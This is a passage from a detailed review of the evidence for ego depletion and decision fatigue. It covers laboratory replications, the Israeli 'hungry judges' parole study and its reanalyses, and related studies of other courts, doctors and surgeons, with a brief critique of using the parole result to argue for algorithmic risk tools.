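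Supporters of the theory led the largest project. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked depletion experts to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well they would work. Twenty laboratories had people cross out either every "e" in a text or only some, following a rule about neighbouring vowels. They then timed how long people persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which were unsolvable. Sixteen laboratories had people write a story, with or without a ban on words containing "a" or "n", and then estimate quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. To guard against bias, a separate team analysed the data before the lead researchers saw it.

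Among the 2,461 people left after preregistered exclusions, the effect size d was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more probable with no effect than with an effect of around 0.3, the size the researchers had assumed in advance. This is moderate evidence against an effect of 0.3 and much weaker evidence against a tiny one. Assuming that some effect exists, the researchers' best estimate of its size was 0.08. In 13 of the 36 laboratories, the depleted group did slightly better. These included the laboratories of Schmeichel and of Mark Muraven, who had helped to create the theory.

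### Replies from the theory's defenders

Baumeister and Vohs criticised the task in their reply to the 2016 result. They said Baumeister had proposed several well-tried procedures, but the organisers had rejected them because they wanted a computerised task that worked in any language. They said he had then passed on a new study by Sripada and colleagues without much enthusiasm. The organisers said they had relied on his recommendation. Sripada's group pointed out that its own participants were paid members of the public who had waited an hour after taking Ritalin or a placebo, and so were probably more committed than students earning course credit.

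These objections are reasonable for a single experiment, but they have less force after the 36-laboratory project, in which experts proposed the tasks, the participating laboratories rated them to decide which to use, and an experimenter gave the instructions in person. Baumeister's recent essay *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* adds that the few successful multi-laboratory replications in social psychology mostly involved live interaction rather than computers. Neither of the projects with a clearer positive result fits this pattern well. The second task in the 12-laboratory project ran on a computer, and the project with the strongest result so far tested some of its participants online.

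Baumeister also argues that most failed replications never depleted anyone, so they did not test the theory. He cites a reanalysis by Junhua Dang in which the 2016 data showed the effect to the limited extent that people had become depleted. But in this kind of analysis, nobody has randomly assigned people to feel depleted. Those who found the first task exhausting may have been less able or less interested to begin with, and so would have done worse on the second task anyway.

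In the 36-laboratory project, people who did the demanding versions of the first task reported much more effort than the others (d = 1.64), but this extra effort did not lead to worse performance on the second task. In the writing task, the difference in reported effort was very large (d = 3.09), yet later estimates were no worse (d = 0.01). The effect was larger among people who said that the first task had fatigued them, as the defenders would expect, but not among those who reported more effort, frustration or lack of motivation. The researchers asked about fatigue only after the second task, so people who had given up early may have reported fatigue to explain their own performance.

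A defender of the theory can still argue that depletion depends on fatigue, which the demanding versions raised by only about 0.24. But this defence undermines the older experiments. In 2008, Vohs and colleagues distinguished depletion from mental fatigue because it appeared after as little as four minutes, too soon for fatigue to set in. In their pilot study, people who made choices felt no more tired than people who rated products. If depletion requires real tiredness, those short choosing tasks should not have produced such large effects. Baumeister now describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue and says that short first tasks are a problem.

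The last argument for the effect rests on an exploratory analysis of all 3,531 people in the 36-laboratory project. The preregistered rules had excluded 30% of them, far more than the researchers expected, so it was sensible to check the full sample. The effect was statistically significant, with a d of 0.08. Baumeister says that the journal's editor told the researchers to bury this result in a supplementary file, but it is in the paper's abstract. The preregistered estimate was 0.06, so the result became significant mainly because the larger sample made the estimate more precise. In the Bayesian version of the same analysis, the data were about equally probable with and without an effect. A d of 0.08 means that an undepleted person would outperform a depleted one about 52% of the time.

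Baumeister argues more broadly that hundreds of published experiments show the effect and almost none show the reverse, whereas chance would produce equal numbers of each. That would be a good argument if researchers published every result, but those who expect depletion and find the opposite have an obvious reason to suspect a faulty experiment and leave it unpublished. In the 2016 project, which guaranteed publication, two laboratories found significant depletion and one found significant improvement.

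### Longer and harder first tasks

The defenders reasonably argue that the first tasks may have been too short. In 2021, Dang and colleagues noted that most first tasks, including their own, took less than ten minutes. Some people may find such a short task exhausting, while others find it a useful warm-up. They cited two studies that used first tasks of an hour or more and found medium to large effects, and predicted that longer first tasks would produce bigger effects.

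In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues lengthened the first of two tasks to between 30 and 40 minutes. It was a demanding form of an exercise in which people look away from a flashing sign. The second was a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but must hold back on some. In 14 samples totalling 2,078 people around the world, the effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples. The data were more than 700 times more probable if there was an effect than if there was none.

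| | First task | People | d (95% interval where given) | Chance that an undepleted person outperforms a depleted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 meta-analysis | Various, mostly short | 198 comparisons | 0.62 | 67% |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | Under 10 minutes | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) | 51% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | Under 10 minutes | 1,775 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 5 to 15 minutes | 2,461 after exclusions | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 52% |
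| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 30 to 40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

Baumeister thinks this result should settle the argument in his favour. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a prominent critic of the theory, accepts the result but disagrees about what it means. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls it about as convincing as results in psychology get. He argues that an effect needing half an hour of hard work is ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers had studied for a century before anyone proposed a special store of self-control. In his view the result does not support the more than 1,000 earlier studies, most of which used short first tasks, and researchers will have to test each of their claims again. That would include the claim that a few minutes of choosing weakens self-control. He puts the necessary sample at about 320 people per study, at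 least five times the size of any of the 2008 choice experiments with two groups.

Inzlicht is probably right about this. The 2025 experiment shows that long, hard mental work impairs performance on a later task, as several theories predict. To show that the effect comes from using up a store of self-control, or from making decisions, researchers would need a comparison group that did equally tiring work of another kind.

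Lin and colleagues had already tried harder first tasks in a set of preregistered experiments in 2020. In their second task, people named the colour in which a word was printed when the word itself spelled a different colour. The researchers analysed the answers with a model in which a person gathers evidence up to a threshold and then responds. After the harder first task, people set a lower threshold, so they responded less cautiously. The speed at which they took in information did not fall, and neither did their ability to suppress the wrong answer. This looks more like unwillingness to make an effort than inability. A reviewer with a lower threshold would decide faster and make more mistakes of both kinds, whereas response bias would increase one kind and reduce the other. The reviewer's sensitivity would therefore fall, even though they could still do the job properly with more time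 on each item.

### From half an hour to a working day

The failed replications are strong evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control uses up a limited resource that other tasks also need. They are much weaker evidence on whether quality falls over hours of the same work. In the largest project, people spent between 5 and 15 minutes on the first task. The reviewer of 200 items works for nearly seven hours, and would finish only about 15 to 20 items in the time taken by the longest first task in the table.

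The two-task design also gives people a change of activity just before the measurement. If fatigue comes partly from the growing appeal of doing something else, or from overuse of one ability, a new task should relieve some of it. Researchers who use this design could therefore miss a decline that would have appeared if people had continued with the first task. The reviewer gets no such change at item 180, which demands the same kind of judgment as item 179.

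The 2025 result is equally unsafe to extrapolate. A d of about 0.3 after 35 minutes does not imply a d of 3 after six hours, because performance may level off, people pace themselves, and working days include breaks. The laboratory tasks were also unfamiliar, repetitive and probably dull, and participants had little reason to do them well, unlike a loan officer whose mistakes cost money.

Comparing people who make choices with people who only consider the options is still the right way to test for decision fatigue. A convincing experiment would last a full working day and have hundreds of people in each group. At the end, both groups would make the same new set of choices, with known right answers.

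## The Israeli parole-board study and its critics

The best-known field result on decision fatigue is far larger than any effect in the big laboratory replications. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported that Israeli parole judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Daniel Kahneman, who edited the paper, described the result in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The legal scholar Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found well over a thousand citations of the study.

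Danziger and colleagues suggested the status-quo theory as an explanation, but acknowledged that they had not directly measured anyone's mental resources. Their critics have mostly accepted that approvals fell within sessions, but have argued about how far and why.

### The rulings

The study covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 20 years' experience on average and sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised them. In 78% of the cases a prisoner asked for parole. In the rest, a prisoner or parolee asked for a change of conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. Judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

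Two meals split the day into three sessions. Judges stopped at around ten for a sandwich and fruit, for 38 minutes on average, and at around one for lunch, for 57 minutes on average. They heard an average of 7.8 cases before the first break and 11.4 between the breaks, which leaves only three or four for the afternoon. The study covered 50 days, so each point on the curve is based on at most 50 rulings, and the points late in each session are based on far fewer.

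Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a favourable ruling when the others stay the same. They controlled for the severity of the crime, the months served, the number of earlier imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, the individual judge, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. Each further case in the day lowered the odds by 7% to 8%, and cases near the start of a session had an extra advantage. They also checked whether judges became strict after filling a daily quota of approvals. Judges who had already granted many requests were more likely to grant the next one, which is the opposite of what a quota would cause.

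The argument that rejection is the easier option is based on the effort each ruling took. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and their written verdicts averaged 90 and 47 words respectively. Favourable rulings may be longer because they need more justification, or because strong requests come with more material to discuss.

The result most relevant to decision fatigue compares the number of cases completed with the time elapsed in a session. When Danziger and colleagues put both into one regression, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. They took this as a hint that making decisions wore the judges down more than the passage of time did, but warned that the two measures rise together (their correlation was 0.72). The result may also reflect the strength of the requests. Rejections are quicker, so if two judges are both 40 minutes into a session,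 the one who has finished more cases has probably heard weaker requests. If weak requests come in runs, that judge's next one will probably be weak too.

The decline is also oddly abrupt for fatigue. After lunch, the odds of a favourable ruling were about 18 times as high for the first case as for cases from fourth place onwards, and about 2.4 times as high for the second. The third case had no reliable advantage. Six minutes of work is unlikely to exhaust a judge who has just had nearly an hour's break. These ratios are rough because each rests on so few cases, and the advantages in the two earlier sessions were smaller and less regular. Still, the advantage is so concentrated in the first case that it is worth asking whether first cases were different from later ones.

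### How the cases came to be in that order

Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons for treating the order of cases as arbitrary. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know the details of upcoming cases, because a clerk supplied them only when each prisoner appeared. With rare exceptions, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Lawyers could not see the hearings while they waited, and they left through a different door, so those still waiting could not easily learn how many cases had been heard or whether the judge had eaten.

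Neither the lawyers nor the board members questioned seemed to know that timing mattered. When the researchers asked 23 lawyers what influenced rulings, none mentioned a case's place in the sequence. They also showed 16 board members three descriptions of how rulings might vary with order, and none chose the one that matched the data. Fifteen chose no relation, and one chose a rise through each session. If lawyers did not know that an early hearing helped, they had no reason to compete for one. But an order can still arise from habit or convenience, without anyone meaning to favour particular prisoners.

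The prisoners' records are good evidence that cases were not sorted by anything in the case file. Of 20 correlations between a case's position and the seriousness of the prisoner's record, four were significant, all small and not all in the same direction. The first three prisoners in a session averaged 1.91 earlier imprisonments and the last three averaged 1.95. About 98% of each group had a rehabilitation plan. The first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made their rulings less favourable. However, the researchers did not at first account for whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

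In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, called the finding too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising, and he wanted to see the same pattern in another group of judges. Jonathan Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

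### Lawyers and postponements

Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this account in a letter to the same journal. They reanalysed the original data, collected some of their own, and interviewed people who worked on the hearings, including a panel judge. The interviewees said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last in each session. Those prisoners were less likely to succeed. A lawyer with several clients could choose the order of their cases and might well start with the strongest.

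Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained after they controlled for legal representation. They said the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and lawyers with several clients on the same day were too rare to matter. Chatziathanasiou points out that their evidence on prisons came from only 5 of the 50 days. He also notes, as other critics have, that they did not report how much the decline shrank once they controlled for lawyers.

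That omission matters because the dispute is about the size of the effect. Hearing prisoners without lawyers last can lower the approval rate by no more than the gap in success rates between prisoners with and without lawyers. For this ordering to produce a fall from 65% to nearly zero, prisoners without lawyers would have to lose almost every time. The ordering is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could easily explain part of it. The trend could remain significant after controlling for lawyers whether that part is small or large.

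Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that Danziger and colleagues had counted postponements as rejections. Danziger and colleagues did so because the prisoner stayed in prison in the meantime, but the board looked at postponed cases again about a month later on average. Of the 1,112 rulings, about 400 were favourable, 370 were final rejections and 345 were postponements, so postponements made up 48% of the rulings counted as rejections. Without them, the judges ruled for the prisoner 52% of the time, not 36%.

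A postponement could be a symptom of fatigue, since putting a case off is even easier than rejecting it, but it could equally mean that a document was missing. In a later collection of cases from the same boards, 33% of all cases were postponed for administrative reasons, close to the 31% postponed for any reason in the original data. Many of the original postponements were therefore probably not judgments about the prisoner. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard excluded the postponements and found that the success rate still fell, from about 75% to 42%. This is a large decline, but it is about half the size of the one originally reported, and it ends well above automatic refusal.

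### An effect too large to believe

Some psychologists also distrusted the result because the effect was so large. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% in favorable rulings corresponds to an odds ratio of 35, or a d of 1.96. That is about 20 times the largest effect found in replications of ego depletion that used short first tasks.

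Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, went further and argued that the finding should be dismissed because no plausible psychological mechanism could produce an effect that large. He compared it with a database of psychological effects in which the largest, with an effect size of 2.26, is that psychological ratings are reliable, which is close to a tautology. If hunger affected people this strongly, he argued, society would fall into minor chaos every day shortly before noon, or would have organised itself to prevent it.

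Lakens's argument is strong against the curve as people usually describe it and weaker against a milder decline. The near-zero endpoint depends on the last few positions in each session, which exist only when the judge heard many cases before stopping. Danziger and colleagues report in their supplement that the fall is about 45 percentage points, rather than 65, when they plot only the first 80% of cases in each session. In *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*, one of the earliest news reports, Yong (2011) noted in a footnote that the rate did not quite reach zero on most days. Other coverage mostly reported the 65-point fall.

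The judges did issue the rulings in the records, so if fatigue could not have caused the whole decline, something else caused at least part of it.

### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner proposed an explanation that involves neither fatigue nor unfair ordering. He simulated an ideal judge who hears cases in random order and never errs or tires. As in the real data, 36% of rulings are favourable, and those take longer. The judge works to a rough time limit of about an hour and takes a break before any case that would run past it. The simulated approval rate fell steeply with a case's position in a session, in a curve that Glöckner considered comparable to the real one in shape and size.

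The curve falls because short cases fit into the last few minutes and long cases do not. With 15 minutes left, nearly any case fits, so the cases the judge hears are a fair sample. With five minutes left in Glöckner's example, only 12% of the favourable cases still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36 favourable and 64 unfavourable cases are waiting, about 4 of the favourable and 29 of the unfavourable ones fit. A judge who starts only cases that fit will therefore rule favourably in about 13% of them.

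The size of this artefact depends on how much cases vary in length. The shares are 12% and 46% if lengths follow a bell curve around their averages with a standard deviation of about 2 minutes. Danziger and colleagues reported a much larger standard deviation for the real cases, about 5 minutes for both kinds of ruling. The table shows the results with that spread.

| With five minutes left, out of 100 waiting cases | Glöckner's example | With a standard deviation of 5 minutes |
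|---|---|---|
| Favourable cases that still fit, out of 36 | 4 (12%) | 12 (32%) |
| Unfavourable cases that still fit, out of 64 | 29 (46%) | 31 (48%) |
| Favourable share of the cases that fit | 13% | 27% |

With the more realistic spread, the favourable share falls from 36% to 27% rather than to 13%. A bell curve this wide includes some negative times, which are impossible, but a skewed curve with the same averages and spreads fits case lengths better and gives about 26%. The share falls further when fewer than five minutes remain. Even so, clock-watching probably explains less of the decline than the simulated curve suggests.

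Clock-watching also has trouble with the beginning of the session. In the model, the first case after a break is the one that did not fit before it. Long cases are more likely to run into a time limit, in proportion to their length, so the expected favourable share among such cases is

0.36 × 7.37 ÷ (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) ≈ 0.44

or 44%, regardless of the spread. That is higher than the overall 36% but well short of the 65% in the real data. Glöckner suggests that judges sometimes plan around sets of cases, such as all those from one prison, which would also raise the rate for the second and third cases. This is plausible, and it matches what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard in their interviews. But it adds an assumption to the model that he did not simulate.

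The more serious question is whether a judge could know how long the next case would take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replies that a rough guess would be enough, and that judges might base one on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. A clerk's manner might also give them a clue. The researchers did not control the courtroom, so they can't exclude such cues.

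Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the case that runs past the limit. The decline then disappeared, but it returned when he plotted only the first 95% of the cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done to avoid points based on very few rulings. This trimming removes favourable rulings in particular, because the last case before a break is more likely to be long, and long cases are more likely to be favourable. With the trimming and a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, approvals fell by roughly 15%. Trimming alone therefore cannot explain a fall of 45 or 65 points. Nor can it explain the clear decline that Daljord and colleagues found in their regression, which used all 1,112 rulings.

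### Whether granting parole tires a judge

Daljord and colleagues assumed that the cases came in random order and tested the status-quo theory, which implies that granting one request makes a judge less likely to grant the next. In their regression on the pooled rulings, each case already heard in a session lowered the odds of a favourable ruling by about 34%, and each request already granted raised them by about 43%.

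Together, these two effects are nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. After a rejection, the next prisoner's odds of parole fall by about a third. After a grant, the two effects nearly cancel, so the odds fall by only about 6%. If approvals are the tiring decisions, it is hard to see why judges would become stricter almost entirely after rejections.

This result could arise if judges become strict at different rates but the regression assumes a single rate, because the slower judges' long runs of approvals would then look like approvals causing approvals. Daljord and colleagues therefore let the rates differ between judges. The average effect of an earlier approval fell by about half but stayed positive. It was clearly positive for two of the eight judges, and for three it was negative but too imprecise to be strong evidence. Only one judge showed all three patterns that the status-quo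 theory predicts: a decline within sessions, a recovery after breaks and a lower chance of approval after an earlier approval. Two judges showed no clear decline or recovery. The data are too limited to establish each judge's pattern, but they give the theory little support.

Similar rulings might also cluster because similar cases arrive together. A van might bring several prisoners with good records, or a lawyer might arrive with three strong clients. Rejections take less time, so a session of mostly weak requests would reach position 12 or 15 more often than a session of mostly strong ones. The late positions would then contain mostly rulings from weak sessions, and the approval rate would appear to fall with position even if it stayed constant within every session. Glöckner noticed this kind of selection and found that a weak link between consecutive rulings barely changed his simulated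 curve, but he did not test the stronger clustering that whole sessions of similar cases would produce.

### New cases from the same boards

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new cases by hand from the files of the same Israeli parole system for 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four authors, Levav and Liora Avnaim, had also co-written the original study. The new data covered 2,360 cases and nine judges. The researchers removed 779 postponements, 91 cases in which the two sides had already agreed, and 454 requests about something other than new parole. After further exclusions, mostly for missing or inconsistent records and very long prison sentences, they analysed 804 rulings from 82 days.

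Approvals fell from about 60% for the first cases in a session to around 30% for the last. The researchers removed postponements and did not trim the ends of sessions, so this decline does not come from postponements or from the trimming that Glöckner criticised. Elsewhere in the paper they put the advantage of an early hearing at up to 20 percentage points, so the 30-point fall is best taken as the upper end of their findings. The table compares the versions of the decline, using Glöckner's conversion from odds ratios to d.

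| Version of the decline | Start of session | End of session | Odds ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rulings, first 95% of each session | 65% | 5% | 35 | 1.96 |
| Original rulings, first 80% of each session | 65% | about 20% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, without postponements | 75% | 42% | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Meier and colleagues, new cases | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Meier and colleagues tested the earlier objections. About 40% of the prisoners had a lawyer. The researchers compared prisoners with the same representation, reweighted the sample so that the groups matched on other characteristics, analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and accounted for the lawyer's experience. They concluded that lawyers did not drive the decline. Eleven other recorded characteristics were balanced across positions. They also tested several predictions of Glöckner's clock-watching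 account and found little evidence that the decline came mainly from judges aiming for a certain session length. Like Daljord and colleagues, they found that a grant made the next grant more likely.

These tests answer the lawyer objection better than the 2011 reply did. The order of cases remains less certain, partly because accounts differ. According to the original paper, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. That can hardly have been the rule for most prisoners if only 40% had a lawyer, as in the new sample. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers could disrupt it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees described a session organized around one prison, with prisoners who had no lawyer going last. All three accounts may hold on different days, but the order is random by design only in the second.

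The rest of the paper contains a clue that the researchers do not treat as one. They mainly wanted to find out whether parole reduces reoffending. Prisoners who get parole differ from those who do not, so the researchers treated the order of hearings as if it had been set by lottery. If an early hearing improves a prisoner's chance of parole for reasons unrelated to the prisoner, any difference in later reoffending between early and late prisoners must come from parole itself. Using this method, they estimated that parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 2013 by about 60 percentage points.

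The estimated 60-point reduction in reoffending is startlingly large. About 50% of the prisoners who served their full sentence went back to prison, compared with 37% of those released early, a gap of only 13 points. For a 60-point reduction to be possible, at least 60% of the prisoners whose parole depended on their position in the order of cases would have had to reoffend if refused. These are borderline cases, so one would expect them to be less risky than the typical refused prisoner. The estimate may be imprecise, but it could also arise if prisoners who were less likely to reoffend tended to come before the judge earlier, for reasons that the files do not record. The researchers argue against this, saying that unrecorded differences would have to be much larger than the recorded ones to explain their results.

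### How much of the decline is fatigue

The rate of favorable rulings still falls by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points within a session after postponements are removed and several controls for lawyers are added, and the fall appears in two sets of records. Both sets come from the same parole system and from overlapping research teams, so the same factor may have determined the order of cases in both. Rachlinski asked to see the same pattern in other judges, and that evidence would have to come from wider court records.

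Even a d of 0.7 is about twice the effect of 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work in the best laboratory experiment, and the judges' sessions lasted about an hour. Real cases may tire people more than computer tasks do, but judges also have stronger reasons than students to resist tiredness. More likely, some strong requests came early, some long cases moved to the other side of a break, and the judges perhaps became somewhat stricter as well. The records do not contain enough information to estimate how much each factor contributed.

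If the judges did become stricter, their response bias changed, and the records can't show directly whether the late refusals were mistakes. At face value, the reoffending result suggests that judges should have released more of the prisoners they refused late in a session, but this inference depends on whether cases were heard in random order.

The original paper has one piece of evidence that bears on sensitivity, though the researchers did not present it that way. Among men with a rehabilitation plan, they compared the first three cases of each session with the last three. Averaged over four groups based on time served, first-time prisoners succeeded in about 59% of early cases and men with one earlier imprisonment in about 43%. Late in the session, the rates were 20% and 16%. The odds of success for first-time prisoners were about 1.9 times those of the other men early on and 1.3 times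 later, which could mean the judges came to pay less attention to a prisoner's record. Several of the groups contained fewer than 20 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The same comparison with more rulings could show whether late decisions were less discriminating rather than just harsher.

### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

The result also comes up in debates about whether courts should use AI. Critics of software that gives judges a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending, such as the commercial tool COMPAS, warn that it may be biased and that its workings are secret. Supporters often reply that human judges are biased too. Chatziathanasiou quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who cited judges' hunger before lunch as an example of the biases that critics of algorithms overlook. He found similar references in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces.

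He objects that the evidence cannot support this argument. Automated tools have their own risks, such as judges trusting recommendations too much, so deciding whether to use them requires knowing accurately how well judges do without them. Almost any alternative looks good compared with a court where a prisoner's freedom depends on when the judges eat lunch. He also worries that overstating the faults of courts damages public trust in them.

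He is right to doubt the famous version of the result. A fall from 65% to nearly zero overstates how badly judges do, and anyone who compares an algorithm with that figure will overrate the algorithm. His doubts apply less to the smaller decline, which has more support now than when he wrote in 2022. But even if fatigue caused all of it, software would not be the obvious remedy. A tired judge with a risk score still has to decide how much weight to give it, and may follow it because that is easiest. Meier and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of requiring judges to take breaks.

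## Records of other judges, clinicians and financial staff

Researchers have looked for the parole pattern in other courts, and in clinics and banks, by checking whether decisions change with the time of day or the number of cases already handled. Many found a change, but its direction differs from place to place and its size is usually much smaller than the fall in the Israeli records.

### Other courts

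Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, analysed 96,318 arraignments from 2010 to 2015 in a large American city, nearly 90 times as many rulings as in the original parole study. An arraignment is the first hearing after an arrest. The judge either releases the defendant unconditionally until the next court date or imposes a restriction. The restriction is usually bail, a sum the defendant loses by failing to return. Only about 7% of defendants could pay their bail on the spot, so setting bail usually meant jail. The 41 judges released 58% of defendants.

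This court's routine is better suited to testing for decision fatigue than the parole board's. One judge usually sits for an eight-hour shift, with a meal break at a fixed time and few informal breaks. Defendants appear roughly in the order they were arrested, and judges generally know nothing about a case until it starts. Even so, the mix of cases changes over the day. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., and much of that fall came from differences in the defendants, their charges and the courtroom.

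Shroff and Vamvourellis therefore estimated what the release rate would have been at each hour if the mix of defendants had stayed the same. They combined two models, one of when each kind of case is heard and one of how judges rule on it. The estimate is right if either model is correct, as long as the records contain every difference that matters. On this estimate, release rates fell by about 6 points between 10am and 1pm and by about 6 points between 6pm and the 9.15pm dinner break, but stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. A 6-point fall centred on the overall release rate, from 61% to 55%, is a d of about 0.14 by the conversion Glöckner used, or a fifth of the decline in the newer Israeli cases.

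The lunch break had no detectable effect on release rates. The rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it, with a 95% interval from −2 to 3. If tiredness caused the 6-point fall before lunch, 75 minutes of food and rest should have reversed most of it, but a rise of more than 3 points is outside the interval. The evidence from dinner is weaker because some judges seem to have worked through it. The morning fall more likely came from differences between defendants that the records don't capture, or from something that changes early in a shift and doesn't change back.

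Unconditional release may not be the option that takes the most effort, so Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as a session went on, using 39,157 cases with a recorded request. When prosecutors asked for bail, judges set some amount 57% of the time, so agreement had plenty of room to rise. It did not rise, and it did not clearly fall after lunch.

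Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, collected all the traffic cases heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning during arraignments, but not during trials. Hemrajani and Hobert conclude that fatigue may depend on the context. However, a trial presumably takes more mental effort than an arraignment, so if decision fatigue were the cause, one would expect a larger effect at trials. A simpler possibility is that the cases that were easiest to dismiss tended to be heard early in arraignment sessions.

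Torres and Williams studied 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions for *Tired Judges?* (2022). They measured fatigue by a case's place in the order and by how long the session had lasted. Either measure could mislead if later cases differ from earlier ones. They report that fatigue affected the amount of bail that both judges set, but reduced only one judge's engagement with the hearing. Shroff and Vamvourellis add that the New Jersey data showed no effect on how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation. With so few judges and hearings, one judge's habits or one courthouse's timetable could produce the whole pattern.

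Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, found that asylum judges moved the other way, becoming more lenient as the sequence went on, so earlier applicants fared worse. Breaks did not undo the change, and it was stronger among more experienced judges. Plonsky and colleagues compared five possible mechanisms and concluded that the pattern fits explanations based on motivation rather than fatigue. A judge who has just refused several people might, for example, become reluctant to refuse another. Fatigue would not explain the stronger effect among experienced judges, since experience should, if anything, make judging less tiring.

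Hunger is the other popular explanation for the parole result. Mehmood and colleagues (2023) studied Muslim judges in India and Pakistan during Ramadan, when the length of the daily fast depends on the season and latitude. When fasts were longer, judges acquitted more defendants, and higher courts overturned fewer of their rulings. Fasting is also an act of devotion, so religious feeling may explain the leniency. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger makes judges less lenient, and the lower reversal rate does not suggest that their judgment got worse.

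### Prescriptions, tests and operations

Medical records sometimes show that a decision was wrong, because some prescriptions have no medical justification. Linder and colleagues (2014) examined antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections over the two four-hour sessions of a clinic day. According to Fox News, at 1pm doctors prescribed antibiotics to about 30% of patients who should not have needed them, and at 4pm to nearly 35%. Fox News also reported that doctors were 26% more likely to prescribe in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The 26% is almost certainly the increase in the odds, since a rise from 30% to 35% gives an odds ratio of 1.26, while the probability rises by only about a sixth.

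Prescribing rose both for infections that call for antibiotics and for those that don't. This looks like a shift in response bias, with doctors becoming readier to prescribe to everyone and no sign that they became worse at telling the two groups apart. The shift still harms patients who get a useless drug. But it accounts for a small part of unneeded prescribing, because 30 of the 35 unneeded prescriptions per hundred patients would have happened at 1pm too.

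The main alternative to fatigue here is that clinics run late. Writing a prescription can end a visit quickly, while explaining why the patient doesn't need one takes time, so a doctor who is half an hour behind by 4pm has a reason to prescribe even when alert. Maier et al. (2024), in *Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners' prescribing decisions*, found that as the day went on, Australian general practitioners prescribed more of the antibiotics that are commonly overused and fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs. They took this as a sign of fatigue, but lateness can also explain it, since prescribing these preventive drugs requires a conversation about a problem the patient may not have come in with. They found no convincing change for opioids and benzodiazepines, which patients may press for.

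Orders for cancer screening show a larger drop. *Decision fatigue erodes doctors' judgement as the day progresses* (Rowley, 2019) reported on a study of 33 American primary care practices. Doctors ordered breast cancer screening for 64% of eligible patients seen at 8am, 49% at 11am, 56% at noon and 48% at 5pm. Orders for bowel cancer screening also fell during the morning and picked up at noon. A screening test that guidelines recommend is usually the right choice, so the missed orders are probably a loss of quality. The cause is less clear, because screening is easy to leave for another visit, and a doctor who has fallen behind by 11am may drop it and then catch up around midday.

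Surgeons' decisions changed even more in *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making* (Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues, 2019). The study covers 848 appointments over 133 shifts at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, where surgeons decided whether to schedule each patient for an operation. It uses an appointment's place in the shift as a proxy for fatigue. In an interview titled *Tired Surgeons Schedule Fewer Surgeries*, the researchers explain that the hospital's booking procedure should make a patient's slot unrelated to the type or severity of the problem. The surgeons also earned nothing extra by operating.

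Reports of the size of this effect disagree. Linköping University (2019) reported that about 40% of first patients and 20% of last patients received operations, a gap of 20 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 33 points, presumably from a statistical model rather than the raw rates. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites the finding as "33% less likely", which is a relative fall, but a fall from 40% to 20% would make an operation 50% less likely. If each shift supplied one first and one last patient, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way from chance alone.

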